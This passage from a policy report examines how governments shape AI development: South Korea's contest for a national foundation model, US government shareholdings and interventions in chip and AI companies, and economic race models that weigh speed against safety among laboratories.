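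A Chinese regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, but it would learn very little from the national test about whether the model could help with a cyberattack. Britain's AISI can test for that, but it can't make the company act on the results. If British law let AISI delay the release of any model that crossed an agreed danger threshold, companies could no longer ignore its findings. But they might become less willing to show AISI their unfinished safeguards, so the law would also have to guarantee access.

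Even a tester with both powers could be too late if it tested only models about to be released to the public. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its own staff were using GPT-5.5 widely before outside testers had finished testing it.

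## South Korea's government contest for a national AI model

The South Korean government is developing a national AI model through a contest among private companies. The Ministry of Science and ICT lends the contestants chips, judges their models about every six months and drops the weakest, until two teams remain. The contest began in 2025 as the "independent AI foundation model project". A foundation model is a large general model that other developers adapt to their own uses. The ministry originally wanted a Korean model that performed about 95% as well as the world's leading models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026).

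### What the contestants receive

Fifteen groups applied. The ministry cut them to ten based on written proposals, then to five after presentations, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. On 4 August 2025 it announced the winners, which were groups led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. Upstage was the only start-up among the five leaders. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams* reports that the ministry gave high marks for in-house development and for letting others use the models.

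The main prize is access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. Renting 1,000 of them for one team cost the government 31 billion won ($23 million) in the second half of 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*. In the first half of 2026, support per team rose to the equivalent of 768 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Support then rose to about 1,000 chips, at around 40 billion won per team for six months, according to Seoul Shinmun's *한국 대표 독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 3파전…모티프 탈락* (2026). SK Telecom had to wait until the third round for its chips because it was also renting GPUs to the government, DigitalToday reports. The government also helps pay for staff and for training data that the teams share.

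These are small sums for AI. If three teams received chips in each half-year, renting them through the end of 2026 comes to roughly 300 billion won ($225 million). Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure every three or four days in the first nine months of 2026.

### How much of the model must be Korean?

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user feedback for 25. LG AI Research led in all three, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI.

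Naver Cloud lost its place because the rules required teams to train their models from scratch, and it had used technology from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Korea Herald reports that Naver Cloud had fine-tuned existing foreign models, meaning it had trained them further, but Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) identifies the problem as an encoder's weights, the values it learned in training. An encoder turns images or sound into numbers that the rest of the model can process. If Inven Global's account is right, only one component came from abroad, which is a much milder fault than adapting a whole foreign model.

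Critics also claimed that Upstage's model resembled one from China's Zhipu and that SK Telecom's configuration was similar to DeepSeek's, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *LG AI Research discloses details of K-Exaone* (2026). Both teams advanced, possibly because a company that borrows a published design, unlike one that borrows weights, still has to train the model itself.

The rule is stricter than independence requires, because Alibaba cannot take back an encoder that someone has already downloaded. A team that trains every part itself learns how to replace each one and avoids inheriting hidden faults from another company's training. But it uses scarce chip time to rebuild parts it could have downloaded for free.

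The ministry then opened an extra place to the eliminated teams and newcomers. Naver Cloud and NC AI declined, as did Kakao, which had missed the original five. An industry insider told Korea JoongAng Daily that many companies saw little to gain compared with the risks (*Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). Only two groups applied, led by Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs, according to DigitalToday's *Additional call for Dokpamoh project receives applications*. Motif, a small start-up, won the place and had from February to July to build its model.

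### The best benchmark score was not enough

For the second round, the ministry kept the same three weights but made the tests harder. According to Segye Ilbo's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…한국 AI 글로벌 3위*, the largest part of the benchmark score came from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

| Part of the score | How the points were divided | Average score | Gap between first and fourth |
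|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (40 points) | Intelligence Index 25, tests by Korea's National Information Society Agency 15 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts (35 points) | Ten specialists; 15 points for plans to spread AI through industry | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users (25 points) | 49 professional users 15, 185 members of the public 10 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif, although its model scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, the highest of the four. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung explained that Motif had done worse than the others on usability (정, 2026, *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*). Upstage, by contrast, had tested its model on the Korean web portal Daum, and SK Telecom had supplied one for defence work.

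The team with the best index score could still lose. If the ministry converted the index directly into points, a model scoring 47 would get 11.75 of the 25 points and a model scoring 31 would get 7.75. That four-point lead would be smaller than the gap between the best and worst teams in the user ratings.

Motif demanded its detailed scores, Edaily reports. The ministry released scores for each category two days after the announcement, following complaints described in Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). The ministry defended its criteria as a "moving target" that it adjusts every six months, in consultation with the teams, to keep up with the technology.

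Adjusting the tests makes sense when models improve this fast, but vague criteria give losers reason to doubt the result. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) collects proposals for the third round. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University wants the ministry to set specific usability targets in advance. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University suggests measuring response times and running costs instead of users' impressions. He also thinks a foreign index should count for no more than 20–30% of the score, because otherwise Korean public money is spent on raising models' rank on a foreign leaderboard. The Intelligence Index, at 25%, was already within that range.

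### Results against the 95% target

Motif's model scored 47, about 75% of the 63 that the leading Claude Opus model scored on the same index. Reaching 95% would have required a score of about 60. The gap between the best Korean model and the world leader had narrowed from 19 points in the first round to 16, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. But the 16-point figure depends on Motif's model, which the ministry then dropped from the contest.

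LG AI Research has since reported a large improvement. In its own tests, K-EXAONE 2.5, released in November, scored 74.6 on an office-automation test, almost level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 74.9. The company also claimed that performance across 24 benchmarks had risen by more than 70% since its July model, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). But in July it had reported an average of 70.1 across 24 benchmarks, and a 70% rise would bring that to 119. If the scale ends at 100, the two claims must rest on different tests or scoring methods. The third round will provide a better comparison.

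It is hard to tell how much of Korea's progress came from the contest. Stanford University's count of notable Korean models rose from one in 2024 to eight in 2025, which put Korea behind only the United States and China. But the contestants unveiled their first models on 30 December 2025, so the contest explains at most part of that rise. Motif is better evidence that the support mattered. It was not one of the original five, and after about half a year with public chips it had the highest Korean score on the index. Motif said it could not have done this without the government giving a small start-up the chance.

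### Safety in the scoring and in the law

The Asia Business Daily reported that early plans for the contest included safety checks in the tests. The published scoring for the second round has no separate mark for safety. The experts praised LG AI Research for managing its model's risks, so safety had some influence on their 35 points. The National Information Society Agency's tests may also include safety questions. But a team that scored badly on safety could make up the loss in other areas.

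LG AI Research has an internal ethics committee that examines four kinds of risk, including social safety and future risks. The company reported that K-EXAONE 2.0 averaged 94.6 in tests of Korean social norms, global ethics and geopolitical context, against 65.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro Max, according to The Korea Herald's *LG unveils Korea’s largest AI model with 750 billion parameters*. A company naturally does well on tests it selects, and a model that respects Korean norms may still be able to help with a cyberattack. The ministry rewarded openness when it chose the teams, and LG released this model for anyone to download, so the company can no longer withdraw it.

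South Korea does have a public body for testing such abilities. Its AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute. It evaluates models, studies risks and works with similar institutes abroad. Like its British counterpart, it is not a regulator and cannot stop a model's release.

Companies' legal duties come from the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies whether or not a company is in the contest. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label what it produces. Those offering AI for high-impact uses, such as medical care or hiring, must manage the risks and provide human oversight. The Act's strictest safety duties, which are to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to prepare for accidents, apply only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. The maximum fine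 is 30 million won (about $22,000), and the government promised at least a year without fines.

The contest's models probably fall below that threshold. If each B200 does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 1,000 of them do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ in six months, a sixth of the threshold. Teams can add their own chips, but they would need several times as many to reach the threshold. So for now, the ministry could do more for safety through the contest's scoring than through the strictest part of the Act.

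### Elimination and deadlines

Repeated elimination limits the soft budget constraint, because a team cannot count on keeping its chips if its model performs poorly. This limit is weaker for the companies behind the teams. DigitalToday reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised eliminated companies "continued support and opportunities". Naver Cloud and Kakao are also among three cloud companies that share 13,000 GPUs in a separate state programme worth 1.46 trillion won, according to the OECD's entry on the *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). Some help for eliminated companies is sensible, since their engineers and models remain useful, but companies that expect help have less to fear from elimination.

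The deadlines pressure the teams more than the threat to their budgets does. LG AI Research planned its first model around the time and chips available and used only about half its data, according to The Korea Herald's *LG's K-Exaone breaks into global top 10 AI rankings*. If a team with six months to build a model stops for a month to investigate a dangerous ability, it loses a sixth of its time while its rivals carry on, and nothing in the published scoring compensates for the lost time.

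The ministry could fix this fairly easily. It could require every model to pass tests run by the AI Safety Institute before the other scores counted, so that no team could trade safety for usability. It could also move the deadline for all the teams when one of them reported a serious problem. Even a few points for safety would matter, because the differences between the teams in the second round were slight, according to Ryu.

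### From a contest to a state shareholding

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are now in the third round, and the ministry expects to choose the two finalists in February 2027. Under the original plan, the finalists would then have had a year to bring their models up to global standards. In 2026 the ministry concluded that the contest could not produce a model to match the leading American ones, especially after Anthropic's Mythos showed how well AI could find flaws in software. It now aims to bring the contest's models close to the best open-weight ones and wants a separate programme to develop a frontier model.

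The government proposed investing 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in that programme in 2027, about 15 times the estimated chip rent for the contest so far. According to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026), 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won would buy training data. Private investors would have to match the public money. SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대* notes that the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, but that the ministry's explanation was only about two pages long.

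Rising costs may lead the government to choose companies largely on their plans instead of comparing finished models, as with the military aircraft that Charles Hitch described. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that people will use the contest's models once a frontier model exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University replies that smaller models have their own uses, and warns against paying twice for the same data.

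The state would also become a shareholder. Bae told parliament in October that officials had first considered giving the work to the two finalists, but feared accusations of favouritism and chose an open call with state investment (이, 2026, *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다*). He added that failure could do serious economic harm and that the government had to make the programme succeed. Investors may reasonably expect a rescue if the money runs out, whereas the contest's eliminations were well suited to preventing that expectation.

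The new programme would also trigger the AI Basic Act's strictest duties, since 10,000 chips would pass the 10²⁶ threshold in under four months even if they were no faster than B200s. The science ministry administers the Act, so it would supervise the safety of a model in which the government owned shares. The ministry could reduce this conflict by setting investment terms, before any company receives the money, that specify the safety tests and give someone outside the ministry the power to halt a release.

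## The United States government as shareholder and gatekeeper

South Korea plans to buy shares in a company that builds AI models. The American government has already bought shares in chipmakers, and its officials have discussed taking stakes in AI laboratories. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, counted 41 companies in which the government held stakes by December 2026, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. None of the leading AI laboratories had given or sold it shares. But the government can also influence companies in which it holds no shares, and it did so several times in 2026.

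### Intel and the other shareholdings

In August 2025 the government agreed to take a 9.9% stake in Intel, which designs processors and runs its own chip factories, for $8.9 billion. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* explains that the government had already awarded Intel this money, partly as grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, but had not yet paid it. The government therefore received shares for money it had previously promised without requiring any.

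Days before the deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Trump then suggested the stake and Tan agreed. An Intel shareholder quoted in Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal* objected that a president should not be able to get 10% of a company by threatening its chief executive. But the deal has so far been profitable for taxpayers, with the shares worth $36 billion in April 2026, four times what the government paid, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

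The government is Intel's largest shareholder, but its stake is passive, with no board seat, governance rights or special right to information. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that the government may buy another 5% of Intel if the company gives up majority control of its factories. This discourages Intel from selling them but doesn't affect its other decisions.

The table lists some of the main stakes along with the proposals for new ones.

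| Company | Terms | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares, without a board seat | In place |
| U.S. Steel | A "golden share", which gives a veto over plant closures and some other decisions | In place |
| MP Materials (rare earths) | Preferred shares and a right to buy more, about 15% in total | In place |
| GlobalFoundries (chips) | About 1% or 2% of the shares (reports differ) | Announced in 2026 |
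| Nvidia | None yet | An idea that Trump has not raised with the company |
| OpenAI and its main rivals | 5% each, donated to a public fund | Proposal by Sam Altman |
| Leading AI companies | 50% each, transferred by law | Proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders |

These holdings are small next to China's. In February, CSIS estimated that the US government had committed about $10 billion in return for shares, mostly in Intel. By mid-2023, Chinese government funds had invested about 90 times as much in tens of thousands of companies.

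The US government also has no general law or plan for buying stakes in companies. During the 2008 financial crisis, Congress authorised it to buy stakes in banks. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, told CBS News that the Trump administration has built its portfolio deal by deal, without such approval. He expects Democrats, who won control of Congress in the November midterm elections, to investigate the stakes in 2027.

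A public stake can also lead a company to expect a bailout if it loses money. Gary Hufbauer, an economist quoted by Quartz, warned that a government that invests in a firm tends to give it more money later. The credit rating agency Fitch thought the Intel deal did little to address weak demand for Intel's chips. If that demand had not recovered, officials would have had to choose between rescuing Intel again and losing public money on the first investment.

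### Proposals for a public share of the laboratories

Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in 2025, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households. By July Altman was reportedly proposing that OpenAI give the government 5% of its shares, and that Anthropic, Google and Meta do the same. He compared the fund to Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Creating the proposed fund would probably take an act of Congress.

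PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that Sanders wants to require each leading AI company to transfer 50% of its equity to the public. He argues that companies trained their models on work by writers, artists and others, so the public should own part of the result. He would spend the money on health care, education and housing.

Trump has been enthusiastic but vague. On 5 June he told reporters about "concepts" that would make the American public a partner of the AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that he also said he and Sanders were not far apart on some of the economics. He did not endorse a compulsory transfer of shares. Journalists described talks about companies giving up shares voluntarily, and Anthropic was reportedly not taking part.

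The sums are modest when divided among the whole population. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. A fund that paid out 4% of its value a year would send everyone about $5, or $50 if the stake were 50%. Similar stakes in the other laboratories or a large rise in their value would multiply these amounts, but Altman's version would not replace many people's wages.

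It is also unclear who would control the money. If the returns went to the Treasury, Congress would have to vote on how to spend them. PYMNTS notes that a separate fund could set off further political battles over who runs it.

### Would a public shareholder make a laboratory safer?

A shareholder with the right contract can demand information that a company would rather keep private, such as the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and can press managers to spend more on safety. But the Intel deal gives the government neither power, and officials would learn nothing new about OpenAI's models from a 5% stake on the same terms. A government can also get information without owning shares, as California does through its disclosure law.

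A board seat would be more useful, because directors see internal papers and vote on major decisions. But a single director can be outvoted, and company law generally requires directors to serve the company and its owners. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to argue for caution.

The U.S. Steel arrangement may be the better model for safety. The golden share carries a veto but no claim on the company's profits. A similar share in an AI laboratory could give an agency a veto over one decision, such as releasing a model that had failed agreed tests, and the agency would lose no money by using it. The terms would have to be narrow, since an official with a broad veto could use it to demand favours or punish a company for its politics.

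The main worry about public ownership, as with the Chinese state's stake in DeepSeek, is that a government may regulate a company less strictly if it owns shares in it. DeHaven compares this to a referee with a stake in one of the teams.

The government already takes 21% of company profits in tax, so how much a stake would add to its financial interest in an AI company depends on the stake's size. If a safety rule cost OpenAI $10 billion of taxable profit, the Treasury would lose $2.1 billion in tax. A public fund with 5% of the shares would lose another $0.4 billion, its portion of the remaining $7.9 billion, which would raise the government's total loss by about a fifth. With a 50% stake, the total loss would be about $6 billion, nearly three times the lost tax. A stake would make a larger proportional difference at a laboratory that pays little tax because of past losses. Voters can also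 notice a fall in the value of a public fund more easily than a fall in tax revenue.

Favouritism is the more serious risk with a small stake. The government taxes all companies but would own shares in only a few. If only OpenAI gave the government a 5% stake, officials would have a reason to help it against Anthropic. Altman's plan reduces this problem by including the main rivals, but start-ups and open-weight developers would still be left out. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that a fund may serve mainly to protect the large companies from regulation and competition. If so, 5% of their shares would be a fairly low price for that protection.

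### The Genesis Mission

The government is also paying for AI research directly. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. The mission aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department is connecting its supercomputers and scientific data to AI models for particular fields, such as fusion energy, biotechnology and chip design, rather than trying to build a general model that would compete with Claude or ChatGPT.

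Federal officials choose the scientific problems that the Genesis Mission works on. The president's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), required the energy secretary to propose at least 20 challenges. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then worked with other agencies to expand the list. The secretary must revise it every year, partly to match the administration's research priorities. The order gives private partners no formal say over the list, although they can try to persuade the officials who write it.

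Researchers compete for money to work on these problems. The department's 17 national laboratories provide much of the computing, data and scientific equipment. Laboratories belonging to the department and the nuclear weapons agency lead 87 of the first 278 projects. Universities lead 168, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Jamison's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) lists Anthropic, Oracle and Nvidia among the private partners.

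The budget is harder to pin down, because the figures below probably overlap.

| Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | AI models for science | In the 2025 budget law, for use by September 2026 |
| $293 million | Research projects | On offer in the Department of Energy's first competition |
| $159 million | 12 larger second-phase projects | Awarded in October 2026 |
| Over $5 billion | Contributions from more than 15 agencies | Announced in July 2026 |
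| $1.2 billion | The new office that oversees the mission | Requested for 2027; the House of Representatives' spending bill provided nothing |

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, point out that a president's order cannot create new money or legal powers, so the mission depends on Congress. Trump's 2027 budget request would have moved $1.2 billion from the Department of Energy's Office of Science to the new office and cut funding for biological and environmental research by more than half. The House bill instead gave the Office of Science more than it had in 2026 and left the new office unfunded, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that the lawmakers who wrote the bill still strongly supported the mission's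 goals. They may therefore have objected mainly to taking money from other research. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes reports that his office has diverted research funds to the mission.

Even the full $5 billion is less than 1% of what the four largest American technology companies expect to spend on data centres and other assets in 2026. At that size, the mission can't do much to speed up the development of frontier models, but it could speed up the science that uses them. It also fits Arrow's argument that markets underinvest in research, particularly in fields such as particle physics, where nobody expects a product soon.

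The order treats safety mostly as a matter of security. It requires officials to vet users, protect data and follow the rules on classified information. The energy secretary must report each year on the platform's progress, scientific results and partnerships, but the required subjects do not include accidents or dangerous discoveries.

This omission could matter most in biology. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that combining large biological datasets, powerful models and automated laboratories could make it easier to alter dangerous pathogens. When they wrote in December 2025, the government had withdrawn its policy on overseeing such research and had not finished a replacement. Some of the mission's work is openly military. One challenge is to use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapons components, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies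 Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*.

### A delayed model and a blacklisted company

In mid-2026 the government delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic temporarily limit access to its most advanced models, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*. The evidence is thin, because the article mentions both events in a single sentence, as signs that Washington was becoming wary of advanced AI. If the article is accurate, American officials restricted these models even though the US has no general law requiring approval for new ones. Britain's AISI has no legal power to impose such restrictions.

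A delay like this could prevent harm if officials used the time to test the model or fix weaknesses attackers might exploit. But outsiders can't judge the delay without knowing what the officials were worried about and what the company had to do before release. They also can't tell whether a company with better political connections would have waited as long.

News of Altman's 5% offer came soon after the delay. Artvoice reads the offer as a signal that OpenAI wanted the government as a partner rather than a regulator. Altman had been discussing a public stake for more than a year by then, so the delay did not give him the idea. Still, a company should not be able to offer shares to officials who are deciding whether it may release a product. A law could forbid such talks while a release is under review.

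American agencies evidently don't follow a single plan for Anthropic. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's models at the same time, according to a headline linked in Thubron's article. The Department of Energy had named Anthropic as a partner in the Genesis Mission.

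The Pentagon has a good argument that an elected government, unlike a supplier that sets its own conditions, answers to voters for how it uses force. But the Pentagon could have bought from a competitor without blacklisting Anthropic. A blacklisted company can lose far more than one customer if defence contractors also stop using its products, and other laboratories will have noticed this risk.

The dispute also weakens the case for public ownership as a safety measure. Part of the state wanted fewer restrictions than the company did, although people who want the state to own part of a laboratory often expect it to push for more caution. If the government had held a majority of Anthropic's votes, it could have tried to remove the restrictions through the board.

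Trump has intervened at Nvidia too, although the government owns no stake in it. Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive on 12 November 2026 over a security controversy. The board reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump intervened personally and senior officials gave assurances that his return posed no national security risk, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. Trump holds Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars. The White House told CBS News that outside institutions manage his investments independently and that there was no conflict of interest.

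The government also has a financial interest in Nvidia's exports. Under a January 2026 rule, it receives part of the proceeds from approved sales of advanced AI chips to China. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* estimates the government's share at 15–20%. On $10 billion of sales, that would be $1.5–2 billion. The government also decides whether each sale endangers national security, and it receives this money only if it approves the sale.

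### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

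The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety committees and had promised to admit outside evaluators. The accord could change more at xAI, whose safety work the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had criticised.

The auditors' usefulness will depend on what they check, since an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own safety rules even if those rules are weak. Publishing the auditors' findings would help, because customers and investors could compare the companies. Each company's managers and board would still decide whether to stop a release.

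A company that ignored the accord would face no fine, but it might lose a contract or an export licence. This risk could make the accord stronger in practice than on paper. It would also make enforcement depend on whether the president wanted to punish that company.

### Safety, speed or control?

Most of the public money has gone towards speed and secure supplies. The government bought shares to strengthen American production of chips and minerals, and started the Genesis Mission to accelerate research. A domestic chip industry could help safety a little by making it easier for officials to find out who is buying large numbers of advanced chips, but the Intel deal does not require such buyers to be identified.

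When the government has pressed individual companies hardest, it has usually sought political or military control. It obtained shares in Intel, helped restore a chief executive at Nvidia, and tried to remove Anthropic's limits on military use. The GPT-5.6 delay is the measure most likely to have put safety ahead of speed, but it has also received the least public explanation.

The US government is still far from directing AI development as China's does, and further still from taking over the laboratories. Private investors supply nearly all the money for frontier models, and companies choose what to train. But the president's approval matters more to these companies than it did before 2025. That helps safety only when the president wants caution. Trump said on the day of the accord that he would never "stifle" AI. A president who wanted a model released sooner could also use contracts and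 export licences to press for that.

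## Models and experiments on racing and safety

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it argued that its rivals would carry on without it. Economists study this kind of reasoning with race models, in which each developer divides limited resources between speed and safety while its rivals do the same. These models depend more on rivalry than on ownership, so they also apply to a state laboratory trying to beat another country's.

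### A simple race

In an illustrative model, each of *n* laboratories puts a share *x* of its effort into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its *x* divided by the sum of all the laboratories' shares. If it wins, it avoids disaster with probability 1 − *x*. A safe win is worth 1 to the laboratory, and losing or causing a disaster is worth 0.

If the rivals' shares add up to *R*, the laboratory can expect to earn

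*x*(1 − *x*) / (*x* + *R*).

It should increase *x* until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − 2*x*)(*x* + *R*) = *x*(1 − *x*). The laboratories are identical, so suppose they all choose the same *x*, which makes *R* equal to (*n* − 1)*x*. The equation then simplifies to *n*(1 − 2*x*) = 1 − *x*, and so

*x* = (*n* − 1) / (2*n* − 1).

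This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no laboratory can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is also *x*, which is 33% with two laboratories, 43% with four, and approaches 50% as more join.

Two racing laboratories would both prefer a slower race. At *x* = 1/3, each expects to earn 0.33. If both cut *x* to 0.1, each still wins half the time and expects 0.45. But either could then raise its *x* to 0.23 and expect 0.54, leaving the other with 0.27. An agreement to slow down therefore fails unless each laboratory can check on the other or has some other reason to keep its word.

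A lone laboratory wins however slowly it works, so its best *x* falls towards zero and the danger disappears. This happens only because the model assumes no penalty for delay, which makes a monopoly look safer than it might be. Real developers have bills to pay, investors or ministers who want results, and users who would benefit from having the technology sooner. If working at a quarter of the speed halves the value of winning, the lone laboratory's payoff becomes √*x*(1 − *x*), and it chooses *x* = 1/3, which is as dangerous as the original race between two rivals. How careful a single developer would be therefore depends partly on what it would lose by delaying.

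### What the teams know about one another

Much of the later research builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, and its project succeeds with probability *s*. When *μ* is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

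The model also includes a parameter, *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as in the simple race above.

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. If they know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1, which is complete safety. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), with the same cap. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins and chooses Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second-best. A team with a very small lead therefore has to give up nearly all its safety work to stay ahead.

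The table shows the chance of disaster from these formulas when *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity cuts the 60% to 20%. If laboratories are glad to see a careful rival succeed, they have much less reason to take risks.

In this example, more information makes the race more dangerous, which suggests that laws requiring laboratories to disclose more could increase risk. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, summarise an earlier version of that research as finding that openness reduces risk unless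 the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The teams in the 2013 model also choose their safety level only once, so they cannot respond when a rival speeds up. Being able to respond is one of the main reasons for real laboratories to want information about each other.

### Are more laboratories more dangerous?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, conclude that splitting an industry into more firms makes it more dangerous. They hold the industry's total resources, such as money and chips, fixed. With more firms, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the industry as a whole moves faster and less safely.

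Firms keep racing once there are more than a certain number of them, even though each would expect to lose by building AGI. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that two firms are racing to build AGI. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner, a disaster costs each firm 150, and whoever builds AGI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The winner's expected payoff is 50 − 75, or −25. A firm that drops out expects −75, because its rival still builds AGI. A firm that stays in with an even chance of winning expects −50. Each firm therefore does better by staying in, although both would get zero if neither built AGI. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it. It also gives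 them a selfish reason to support rules that bind everyone.

Polborn (2025) had reached a different result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In this model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, but adding more makes them less reckless. Armstrong and colleagues also found cases in which more teams reduced the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

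A regulator therefore cannot judge a merger between laboratories just by counting how many would remain. The models differ less on the effect of adding a first rival. Going from one developer to two creates the race and, in the simple example, adds 33 percentage points of risk, while going from two to four adds only 10. But that comparison also depends on the lone developer having no reason to hurry.

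### Why racing laboratories go so fast

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each motive contributes to the race. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share *x* of their compute, *K*, to spend on capability research. Capability *F* grows at the rate

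*F*′ = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*),

where *φ*(*F*) increases because better models speed up research. The hazard, or monthly rate of catastrophe, is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *F*′] × e⁻ˢ.

The first term in the brackets is the danger of having a capable model in use, and the second is the danger of training a stronger one. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both. Going slower gives researchers more time to build this knowledge, but it also keeps each dangerous model in use longer.

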